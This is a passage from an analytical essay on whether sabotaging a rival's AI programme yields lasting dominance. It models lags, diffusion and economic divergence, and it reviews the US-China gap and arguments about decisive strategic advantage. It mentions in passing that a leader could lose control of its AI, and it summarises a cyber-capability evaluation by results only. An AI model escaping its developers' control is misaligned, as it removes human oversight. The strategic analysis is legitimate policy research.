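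This objection applies much less to the time lag. Measuring the lag only requires knowing when the follower reaches a level the leader already had, and stretching or squeezing the scale does not change that date.

Errors in the underlying data affect the ratio less than one might expect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would cancel out of a ratio if it affected both rivals' models equally. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the ratio between 2.9 and 3.6.

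A more serious doubt is whether the trend holds outside the tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives horizons for both 50% and 80% reliability. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares the 80% horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolations of METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If capability at real research doubled only once a year, a six-month delay would leave a ratio of 1.4 between the rivals instead of 3.2.

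### Counting missed turns of the loop

We can also measure a delay by how many turns of the self-improvement loop the target misses. If the generation time is constant, this number is the delay divided by the generation time. In a six-month delay, the target misses one turn if each takes six months, six if each takes a month, and 26 if each takes a week. If every turn improves capability by 10%, the resulting capability ratios are 1.1, 1.8 and about 12.

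If the generation time is falling, the number of missed turns depends on when one counts. The target is always where the attacker was six months ago, so it is behind by the number of turns the attacker has completed in the past six months.

In Solomonoff's example, doublings speed up from one every two years to one every three months. A six-month pause at the start puts the target a quarter of a doubling behind. Four years later, without another attack, it is two full doublings behind, with a quarter of the attacker's capability. Anyone assessing the damage just after the strike would miss nearly all of this.

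A strike may not stop every loop. An attack on the largest data centres could interrupt the long training runs that produce new models, while researchers used a few remaining chips to keep improving the software around existing models. The target would lose one cycle of the slow training loop, but few or no cycles of the faster software loops.

### A pause, a loss of level and a loss of speed

So far we have assumed that the strike only pauses the target's work, which later resumes with nothing lost. A power cut at a data centre could have roughly this effect. But a slowing strike could also destroy what the target has already achieved, or make its progress slower once work resumes.

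Even a pause may set a developer back by less than its full length, because research can stop while chip deliveries continue. The economist Li Gan models this in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to pause AI. He assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the pace of research rises with its square root. On these assumptions, a follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs 4.4 months to reach the leader's present level, because it does the same research with more computing power than the leader had at that stage.

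Under the same assumptions, the lag caused by a slowing strike shrinks over time. A target that keeps installing chips during a six-month pause is 4.4 months behind when it resumes, about 3.3 months behind a year after the strike began, and about 1.7 months behind after two years. The lag shrinks even if the target copies nothing from the attacker. It stays constant, as in the simple case, only if the strike stops the growth of computing power as well as the research.

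The target loses level if the strike destroys models, data or code, or deprives it of people who know how to build them. It falls back to an earlier point and has to repeat the progress it had made since. If it is out of action for three months and also returns to where it stood five months before the strike, it ends up eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. An attack that wipes out a training run three months in has a similar effect.

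This kind of damage adds a fixed number of months, so afterwards the gap changes as it does after a pause. The eight months may also be an overestimate, because developers can keep copies of a model in several places, and researchers who remember what worked should need less time to do it again. Losing the researchers would probably be harder to repair.

A loss of speed works differently because the target keeps losing time. In the growth equation, computing power C enters as C^λ, where λ allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.5 and the target loses half its computing power, it progresses at 0.5^0.5, or about 71%, of its former speed. It would progress at half speed if λ were 1, and at about 81% if λ were 0.3.

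Under exponential growth, halving the target's computing power lengthens its doubling time from 3.6 months to 5.1 months. The ratio between the rivals then widens even without explosive growth, reaching 1.4 after six months, 2.0 after a year and 3.9 after two years. If the target restores its computing power after one year, it is about 3.5 months behind and the ratio stays at 2.0. A year at half strength therefore sets the target back less than a complete stop of four months would, but if the target never rebuilds, the delay grows without limit.

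"Rebuilding" here means matching the attacker's computing power, not just replacing what was lost. If computing power doubles every six months, a target that loses half of its chips replaces them within six months, but by then the attacker has doubled its own stock. If both continue at the same rate, the target always has as many chips as the attacker had six months earlier, and its lag in AI development gradually rises and levels off at six months. To close that gap, the target would have to build faster than the attacker.

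However, losing computing power does not necessarily end an explosion. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), extra computing power speeds up both the feedback that drives the loop and the growing difficulty that holds it back, so it can make growth faster without changing whether the loop sustains itself. Likewise, losing computing power should be able to slow growth without changing whether the loop sustains itself. In the hyperbolic example, a target that permanently loses half its computing power at month 0 still heads for an asymptote, but at month 34 instead of month 24.

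A delay does less harm if much of the target's progress comes from copying. In Gan's main scenario, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter increases that to only 13.5 months.

The effect of a promised "six-month delay" on the gap may therefore vary widely. Six months of repairs could leave the target less than six months behind if its chips survive and its stock of them keeps growing, or much further behind if it loses models and staff. The target may not know which has happened until it tries to resume work.

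### Who was ahead before the strike

If one rival was already ahead, a strike that causes the same delay can narrow or widen the gap, depending on which rival it hits. Suppose one state leads by seven months, which is within the range of four to eight months that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Under the assumptions of the simple case, the delay adds to or subtracts from that lead.

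| What happens | Who is ahead afterwards | Capability ratio if capability doubles every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| No strike | Leader, by 7 months | 3.8 |
| Follower's strike costs the leader 6 months | Leader, by 1 month | 1.2 |
| Follower's strike costs the leader 12 months | Follower, by 5 months | 2.6 |
| Leader's strike costs the follower 6 months | Leader, by 13 months | 12.2 |
| Either 6-month strike, followed by equal retaliation | Leader, by 7 months | 3.8 |

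MAIM's defenders mainly have in mind a trailing state sabotaging a leader that is approaching superintelligence. In the example, a six-month delay makes the two sides nearly equal, which is the theory's intended result. Even a 12-month delay gives the attacker a smaller lead than its rival had before.

A strike by the leader is far more threatening. The same six-month delay raises the lead from seven months to 13 and the ratio from 3.8 to 12.2. If growth were hyperbolic and the leader were a month from its asymptote, a 13-month lead would mean a ratio of 14. The claim that delay amounts to dominance is therefore most plausible when the leader attacks.

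Both sides may be unsure which case they are in. If the true lead is somewhere between four and eight months, a strike by the follower that delays the leader by six months could leave either side up to two months ahead. The attacker could believe it had restored a balance while the target believed it had lost the race.

The subtraction is also right only if the follower keeps up its pace while the leader is stopped, and Gan's calculations suggest that followers often don't. If a follower is six months behind and keeps pace entirely through its own research, it catches a stopped leader in six months, as subtraction implies. But in his main scenario, about four-fifths of the follower's progress initially comes from the leader's advances. The follower slows down as less is left to copy and takes 12 months to catch up, so a strike that stopped the leader for 12 months would only bring the follower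 level.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same point about a voluntary American slowdown. Chinese developers draw partly on their own chips, talent and data and partly on American sources, including smuggled chips and the outputs of American models. What matters for a slowdown is how the gap would change once the Americans slowed down, and the current lag does not show that. The same applies to a follower that is considering a strike.

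Another assumption is that the two programmes are equally fast when both are running. A leader may be ahead because it has more computing power, and it would still have that advantage when it resumed. In one of Gan's calculations, a leader stops for 36 months and the follower overtakes it, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, less than four months after restarting. The leader's computing power keeps growing during the pause, and the follower's own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace at the same capability and date.

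This is an extreme example with assumed numbers, and a leader that pauses by choice keeps all its chips, whereas a strike might destroy many of them. But it shows that a follower that overtakes a faster rival may not stay ahead. To gain a lasting lead by force, a follower would probably have to reduce the leader's speed as well as interrupt its work.

### Equal retaliation

If the target retaliates by delaying the attacker for the same number of months, the two delays cancel and the original lag returns, whether it was zero or seven months. In the simple case, the timing of the retaliation doesn't affect the final lag, but until it comes, the attacker has whatever advantage its lead gives it. Under hyperbolic growth, if the target waited from month 12 to month 23 to retaliate, the ratio would rise from 1.5 to 7.

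The later the target retaliates, the more computing power it has to destroy to delay the attacker equally. Suppose both sides have 100 units and the first strike destroys 50 of the target's. With λ at 0.5, this reduces the target to about 71% of its speed. By the time the target retaliates, the attacker has 200 units, so destroying 50 leaves it with three-quarters of its computing power and about 87% of its speed.

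Even if retaliation exactly matches the first attack, it restores only the balance between the two rivals. Both have lost six months relative to every other country, and each has shown that it is able and willing to attack the other's programme.

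## Whether the delayed side can catch up

A target that has lost six months can read the attacker's papers, buy its products, train models on its models' outputs, or steal its secrets, so it does not have to rediscover everything the attacker found in the meantime. Economists call this spread of a leader's advances diffusion. It is the main reason to doubt the argument's third premise, that the target cannot close the gap.

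### Copying against growth

One extra term adds copying to the growth equation. The leader still grows according to dA_L/dt = kA_L^r, but the follower also closes part of the gap:

dA_F/dt = kA_F^r + m(A_L − A_F)

A_L is the leader's capability, A_F is the follower's, and m is the copying rate. If m is 0.1 per month, copying alone closes about a tenth of the gap in a month.

If r is 1, research makes both sides grow at the same percentage rate, so copying makes the follower grow faster than the leader. The capability ratio then falls towards 1 for any copying rate above zero, though this may take years if the rate is low.

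If r is 2, the side with the better AI has the higher percentage growth rate. If R is the ratio A_L/A_F, R itself grows at a percentage rate of:

(R − 1) × (kA_F − m)

kA_F is the follower's growth rate from its own research alone. While kA_F is below m, the follower gains more from copying than the leader gains from being ahead, and the ratio shrinks. Once kA_F rises above m, the leader pulls away. The size of the gap doesn't affect which happens, because the leader's extra growth and the follower's gains from copying are both proportional to the gap.

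The table uses the six-month pause again, with the same growth laws. The target starts copying at a rate of 0.1 per month when it resumes work at month 6.

| Capability ratio | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 18 | Month 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (r = 1), no copying | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Exponential (r = 1), copying | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Hyperbola (r = 2), no copying | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |
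| Hyperbola (r = 2), copying | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

In the hyperbolic case, the target's growth rate passes 10% a month at about month 16. Copying lowers the ratio until then, but afterwards it climbs, reaching about 6.5 by three days before the asymptote. Copying still makes a large difference for most of the two years.

Weaker acceleration is easier to keep up with. If r is 1.2 and the gap is small, the ratio widens only once the follower's growth rate exceeds five times m.

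A permanent lead also requires the acceleration to continue. If growth settles into a fast exponential, as Ord expects, r is effectively 1 from then on, and copying at any constant rate would bring the ratio back towards 1. The attacker's advantage would then be temporary, though perhaps huge, and to make its dominance permanent it would have to stop the copying or use the advantage while it lasted.

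All this treats m as a constant. The main disagreement about diffusion is whether copying would speed up along with everything else or dwindle to nothing.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Davidson's August 2025 Forethought essay describes a scenario without trade or copying in which the largest economy takes an ever greater share of world output, eventually more than 99%. This requires growth to accelerate, which he expects once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, because a country can then turn output into more labour, which produces more output.

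Trade changes the result because growth then depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could outgrow it by trading among themselves. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson finds it plausible that the leader in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

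No country can make everything it needs, however, and the chip supply chain alone runs through many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden end to trade that cuts output everywhere to a third of its previous level. He is not convinced this would stop a determined leader. If the economy were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover the loss, and the leader could also withdraw from trade gradually.

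He takes diffusion much more seriously. Followers can copy what a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew so quickly in the twentieth century. When OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, it made it much easier for others to build similar systems, even though it did not publish the method. Followers can also buy access to a model and train their own on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart.

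The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because they could earn far more by selling abroad. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States, so Davidson expects American AI to instruct German workers in German factories, which would leave the new machines in Germany. A government could forbid such sales, but its companies would lose revenue and might lose customers to Chinese rivals.

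Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their chip export controls.

A slowing strike requires less than this, because to keep one target behind, the attacker only has to outgrow that target and the countries that keep trading with it. The strike might also reduce diffusion, since a state that has just attacked its rival is unlikely to keep selling it advanced AI. But the target would have strong reason to use its intelligence services to catch up.

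Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster who led the AI 2027 scenario, thinks Davidson overestimates diffusion, because people leak, spy and take products apart at a human pace. If one country's progress became 100 times faster, foreign engineers would still need months or years to learn from its products, which would be obsolete by then. Kokotajlo also expects leaks to fall sharply once AIs do the research. No human would hold the important secrets, so spies would have nobody to recruit, and AIs should be easier to keep from leaking than a whole industry of people.

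Davidson answered that followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as well as invention, and that technology probably spreads less through spying than through sales and publication. But he accepted that a six-month lag could be too long in an explosion as fast as the one in AI 2027. In Kokotajlo's reading of that scenario, when the leading project has sped up algorithmic progress a hundredfold, a project six months behind does not yet have AI as good as the best human researchers. Davidson added that if AI progress then levelled off while industry still had years of fast growth ahead, the follower would soon have similar AI and might still catch up.

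Davidson expects m in the copying equation to rise with the pace of research, while Kokotajlo expects it to stay flat or fall. Kokotajlo's point about leaks depends on near-complete automation. None of the work that Anthropic measured in August 2026 was fully autonomous, so there are still many people to recruit, poach or hack.

### When a head start becomes a decisive economic advantage

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, asks when an early lead in AGI fades and when it feeds on itself. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them:

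- the technology gap X, in how capable each bloc's AI is;
- the deployment gap Z, in how widely each bloc uses AI in its economy;
- the hardware gap H, in the chips, data centres and power available to run it;
- the income gap Y, which follows from the others and from a gap in ordinary capital.

The gaps are logarithms of ratios, so zero means parity and 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. In simplified notation, after any initial head start has faded, they change as follows:

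dX/dt = aX + b × (the smaller of Z and H)

dZ/dt = pX − cZ − (a penalty if Z exceeds H)

dH/dt = qY − eH

The number a combines self-improvement and diffusion. A technology gap widens on its own if a is positive and closes on its own if a is negative. At −0.14 per year, the gap halves in about five years. For small gaps, a plays the same role as kA_F − m in the copying equation. The number b measures how much a bloc learns from using AI, p measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and q measures how much extra income goes into hardware. Deployment gaps fade at rate c and hardware gaps at rate e.

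Sytsma separates four cases, according to whether hardware limits deployment and how quickly capital moves towards the more productive bloc.

| | Hardware is plentiful | Hardware limits deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Capital adjusts quickly | Gaps widen if technology and deployment reinforce each other strongly enough | Gaps widen if the leader's income expands its hardware fast enough |
| Capital adjusts slowly | The same condition applies, but income gaps appear later | Income, hardware, deployment and technology can reinforce one another with delays |

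A first-mover advantage is a temporary head start in any of these areas. A decisive economic advantage (DEA) exists when feedback widens the gaps so that the follower cannot catch up in any useful time. The difference therefore depends on the strength of the feedback rather than the size of the lead, since even a large head start fades if the feedback is weak, while a small one grows without limit if it is strong.

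With plentiful hardware, the gaps widen if a is positive. They also widen when a is negative if b × p is larger than c times the size of a. Suppose the technology and deployment gaps would each fade at 0.2 per year on their own, so that c times the size of a is 0.04. If b and p are both 0.9, b × p is 0.81 and the lead grows. In this model, widespread use can therefore produce lasting dominance even without AI that improves AI, because it generates the experience that makes the next systems better.

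Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing most parameter values at random from wide ranges. The leader began three, six, 12 or 24 months ahead in technology, deployment and hardware together. A run counts as a "DEA-100" if the leader's income per person reaches 100 times the follower's within the 20 years, which requires the leader's income per person to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year.

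About half of the runs reached that point, and the gaps closed in about a fifth. In the rest, the feedback favoured the leader but worked slowly, so its income was only about 30% higher on average after 20 years. The length of the head start hardly affected whether the gaps widened, but it did affect how far they widened. The gap reached a hundredfold in about 42% of runs with a three-month head start and 60% of runs with a 24-month one.

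Of the 2,024 DEA-100 runs, 1,942 had a positive value of *a*, which Sytsma treats as the sign of an intelligence explosion. Those runs took about ten years on average to reach a hundredfold gap. In 80 others, the leader reinvested its income in hardware. Feedback between use and improvement was enough by itself in only two runs. That feedback often started a divergence, but the leader then ran short of hardware and needed investment to widen the gap further.

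These frequencies are weak evidence of how likely dominance is in the real world, because they depend heavily on the range chosen for a. Sytsma drew its values evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs, or 2,500, were set up with self-reinforcing technology. Roughly 78% of those runs became DEA-100s, compared with about 5% of the rest. In the model, extreme dominance usually follows within 20 years if technology gaps are self-reinforcing, but rarely otherwise.

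The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on an assumption about diffusion. Sytsma starts from software progress that doubles every six months and supposes that automation makes it four times as fast. Sytsma also assumes that half of that progress matters for the economy and that only a quarter of the speed-up remains after copying. If less remained, the limit would be lower.

#### What the follower can do about it

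Sytsma then tested whether the follower could prevent a DEA-100 by acting once the leader's income was five times its own. "Full-stack denial" combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's research and its investment in hardware. "Ecosystem containment" uses standards, procurement rules and restrictions on suppliers to keep the leader's AI out of other markets.

| DEA-100s avoided | Technology gap feeds on itself | Technology gap does not |
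|---|---|---|
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 1% | 19% |

With self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial usually came too late to prevent a hundredfold gap and delayed it by only about 1.3 years. When the follower acted earlier, denial prevented about a quarter of these gaps. Denial worked well without self-reinforcing technology, although this result is based on only about 80 runs.

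Both packages work mainly by holding the leader back. A target that followed this advice after a strike that slowed it would be retaliating economically, so the results bear more on the value of retaliation than on how well a target can recover by building and copying.

Other strong assumptions in the model are that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, each bloc produces a single good, and nobody loses control of the AI. A DEA remains possible when an appendix relaxes the assumption of perfect replacement. The model includes no explicit trade between the blocs, and governments and alliances react only in the tests of intervention. The strength of each feedback also stays constant for 20 years, although Sytsma notes that imitation may be more effective when the gap is large. If catching up became easier as the gap grew, the leader's advantage would level off at a very large size.

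Sytsma does not treat a DEA as permanent, and the definition excludes large outside shocks. A strike to slow a rival and a retaliatory strike are both such shocks. The head start in the simulations is also broader than a strike would give, because interrupting a rival's AI research leaves its factories and most of its existing AI in use.

### The measured gap between the United States and China

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. Every model at the frontier of Epoch's capabilities index during that period was American.

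Estimates during 2026 varied around that average. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the US frontier (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, 2026). CAISI (2026) later found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier.

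On 16 July, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models in a comparison of front-end coding. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as having reset the race overnight. But *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) showed that the size of the gap depends heavily on the test. Kimi K3 was about a month and a half behind on an index weighted towards agent and short coding tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

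Those figures are based on when American models reached Kimi K3's level. The time lag is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which is longer if the follower is slower. By extending past trends, scaling01 estimated that Chinese developers would need 8.6 to 11 months to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

The official assessment of Kimi K3, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking, where Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models. In 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the software, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 did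 complete the whole attack once in ten attempts, and it outperformed GLM-5.2.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one, as a possible explanation for the gap. A distilled model can learn only what those outputs contain. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so their outputs contain little hacking skill to copy. If this is right, a leader can slow the spread of its most dangerous capabilities by withholding them.

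By November, estimates of the lead were slightly longer again. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put it at six to nine months.

### Computing power as a source of speed

The American advantage in computing power is much larger. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave the United States 77% of the total and China 12%, a ratio of more than six to one. Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at about nine to one. These estimates may not measure the same things, so they do not show that the ratio has risen.

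Parrack argues that computing power is the real American advantage, because more of it means more AI researchers and more experiments at once. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, and he estimates that this makes its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. His estimate corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 in the growth equation, where λ is the allowance for duplicated effort. By the same formula, a strike that destroyed half of the Chinese laboratory's chips would raise the American speed advantage from about 1.9 times to about 2.7 times.

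A follower that slow should fall further behind if it copies nothing. Suppose the leader's capability doubles every 3.6 months and the follower's own research runs at 1/1.9 of that pace. The lag then grows by almost half a month every month. But if the follower also copies just over 3% of the capability gap each month, the lag can stay at seven months indefinitely. This is only an illustration, but it shows how a modest amount of copying could explain a fairly steady Chinese lag despite such a large disadvantage in chips.

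Chinese developers could also make up for scarce chips by inventing more efficient methods. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* points out that this narrows the gap only if the methods help developers with few chips more than those with many. If both benefit equally, a tenfold gap in computing power remains tenfold. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, so American companies can use them too.

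Theft could close the gap much faster than ordinary copying. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight by distilling models, stealing trained models or copying secret methods. He adds that the leading laboratories are not on course to protect themselves against a state. But stealing models would not give the delayed side more chips to run them on, so it could match its rival's best model and still do less research with it.

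#### The curbs of November 2026

The United States is now trying to close several of these routes. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists them as smuggled Nvidia chips, chips rented in data centres just outside China, and the outputs of American models. A new Commerce Department rule restricts access to overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic have tightened their defences against distillation. *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (The News International, 2026) reports that these measures are delaying Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.5.

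Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. If it lost all its overseas computing, it would expect to need 12 months or more, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). A delay that long would at least halve its pace of releases, and it would not take an attack to cause it.

Experts quoted in AFP's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say the curbs also give China a stronger reason to develop its own advanced chips. The curbs might therefore widen China's lag for a few years but make China harder to hold back afterwards. A strike meant to slow a rival could have the same effect. Anthropic argues that export controls and action against distillation will decide whether China catches up by 2028, but Anthropic competes with the companies these measures would hold back.

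These measures are only weeks old. If the lag grows well beyond nine months during 2027 while Chinese developers keep working at full effort, that will be good evidence that copying and foreign chips had been keeping them close.

### What the lag shows about compounding

Over the past three years the lag has neither grown nor shrunk steadily. It seems to have narrowed in the first half of 2026 and may have widened since. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the UK's AI Security Institute found a similar narrowing in hacking skills. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best of them are Chinese. Recent ones performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

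Gaps in test scores have narrowed more clearly. Bloomberg Intelligence put China's shortfall at 10% to 15% on average over the previous year, 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US* (2026). China Daily put it at half the June figure by October. But scores on a test with a maximum tend to converge as everyone approaches it, so this is weak evidence that the underlying lag is disappearing.

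The record is evidence against the third premise, at least for the kind of progress seen so far. The United States has several times China's computing power, yet its lead has not grown each year, as it should have if China had been relying on its own research at that slower pace. Gan's assumption that most of a follower's progress initially comes from the leader's advances would help explain this.

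It counts much less against the first premise, that progress compounds. In the copying example, the target's lag under exponential growth falls from six months to 2.4 at month 12, 1.2 at month 18 and 0.7 at month 23. Under hyperbolic growth, it falls to 2.8, 1.3 and 0.7 at the same points. An observer who measured the lag only in months could hardly tell the two cases apart, although the capability ratio is rising by the end in the hyperbolic case.

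A shorter lag may also cover more progress than a longer one used to. If the whole American frontier is now advancing twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic, China would be further behind in capability even if its lag had fallen from eight months to five.

The record also includes little research by AI so far. At Anthropic, Claude led less than 1% of the measured work in February 2026. Almost everything known about how quickly China follows the United States therefore comes from a period in which people did the research, published some of it, changed employers and talked. Kokotajlo's prediction about leaks is about what happens when people no longer do these things. Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. When Kimi K3 appeared, scaling01 suspected that American companies were holding back their best ones.

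Whether the delayed side can catch up also depends on which side it is. If the United States struck China, China would have far fewer chips than the United States and would depend on copying from it for much of its recovery. If China struck the United States, American laboratories could download Chinese open-weight models for as long as Chinese companies kept releasing them. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, so even an American laboratory that lost all its models could quickly obtain a good substitute. Unless the strike had destroyed most of the country's computing power, the United States would also have several times as many chips as China to improve that substitute.

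## When a lead becomes lasting dominance

A state can be far ahead of a rival in AI and still be unable to make that rival do anything. The argument's fourth premise, that the lead becomes power over the rival, therefore needs its own evidence. The strongest form of that power is what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), which is enough for complete world domination.

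KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014) summarizes the chapter in which Bostrom asks whether a project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and, separately, whether it will use that advantage to form a "singleton", a single agency strong enough to solve all major global coordination problems. A state could therefore hold such an advantage and never use it. Whether a technology gives a state this advantage also depends on its opponents. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

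Later writers have used the term more narrowly. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, applies it to a state that can disable every other nuclear arsenal without suffering unacceptable damage. How long the advantage must last is also unclear, and Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks whether a coup that held power for a few days would count. To judge what a delay can do, it helps to keep four positions apart:

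- being ahead: having better AI than the rival at the same date;
- being able to coerce: making threats that force the rival to give up something it cares about;
- being able to disarm: destroying or disabling the rival's means of retaliation, including its nuclear weapons;
- being able to stay there indefinitely: preventing the rival from rebuilding or catching up.

A six-month delay puts the attacker further ahead or less far behind. People disagree about whether it could also bring the other three.

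### The case that months could be enough

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case that a short lead could be decisive in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. His main analogy is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and the American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, a lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years. It won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000.

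Aschenbrenner expects superintelligent researchers to fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. If they made ten years of progress a year, a lead of two or three years would match the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq. This roughly fits his claim that a lead of one to three years would be decisive. But a six-month lead would equal only about five years of ordinary progress. Military technology would have to advance 40 to 60 times as fast as usual for six months to match the coalition's lead.

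His claim that "mere months" could be decisive therefore depends on an intelligence explosion, during which, he argues, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. The first superintelligences might then be enough by themselves to give a decisive advantage, for example if they could hack and paralyze a rival's armed forces or direct drones that threatened its leaders. He thinks the advantage would probably be decisive even against nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile.

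Bostrom argues similarly. Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If AI improves fast enough, a second project could begin its own rapid rise before the first has finished and still be far less capable when the first reaches superintelligence, as in the hyperbolic case.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this family of views the "dominance doctrine". In its last step, a state that can neutralise its opponents with little loss to itself can use force or threats to stop every other AI programme. That would make its position permanent, because nobody would be left to catch up.

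### How large the gap would have to be

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small gap could ever have this effect. They imagine AI advancing through numbered capability levels. Progress may be continuous enough that a state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. A six-month delay would then be decisive only if AI passed through many levels in six months. People who favour racing seem to assume instead that at some level AI gives its owner dominance over anyone even one level behind.

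They also draw on research into earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons. Better AI can design a drone quickly, but someone still has to manufacture it in bulk, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) similarly argue that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced an extremely rapid leap in military capability and could also undermine nuclear deterrents. If the gains were gradual, rivals could keep up through their own projects.

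An intelligence explosion could produce the rapid leap. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its own AI, in which case no state would hold the advantage. This is a good reason for a government not to count on winning. But the target has little reason to feel safer, because it could lose its independence to either the attacker's government or the attacker's AI.

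Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raises a different objection in a dissenting note to KatjaGrace's summary. He argues that new technologies usually spread before a small group can use them to dominate anyone, and estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold rise in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. This is a strong objection to the idea of one company taking over, but it is much weaker against a superpower, which starts with an army and a large share of the world's output.

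### Nuclear weapons as an obstacle

In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none in 1991, and he thinks this difference matters more than any likely lead in AI.

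Retaliation depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still answer with a devastating one. Before nuclear weapons, Fearon says, conflicts between great powers were like wrestling matches, which the stronger side usually won. Conflicts between states with secure second-strike forces are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

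North Korea is the clearest example of a country that can resist far richer rivals. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have about a thousandfold economic advantage over it but little ability to make it give way on matters it cares about. If he is right, even the hundredfold income gap in Sytsma's simulations might not let a leader dictate to a nuclear-armed follower.

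But nuclear weapons protect some interests better than others. Fearon grants that better AI could help a state seize territory that is not vital to its opponent, and cites a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a case where improved targeting could matter. A rival that fell behind could lose border disputes and foreign markets while remaining safe from invasion. That would be a serious loss of power, but it would fall far short of Bostrom's definition.

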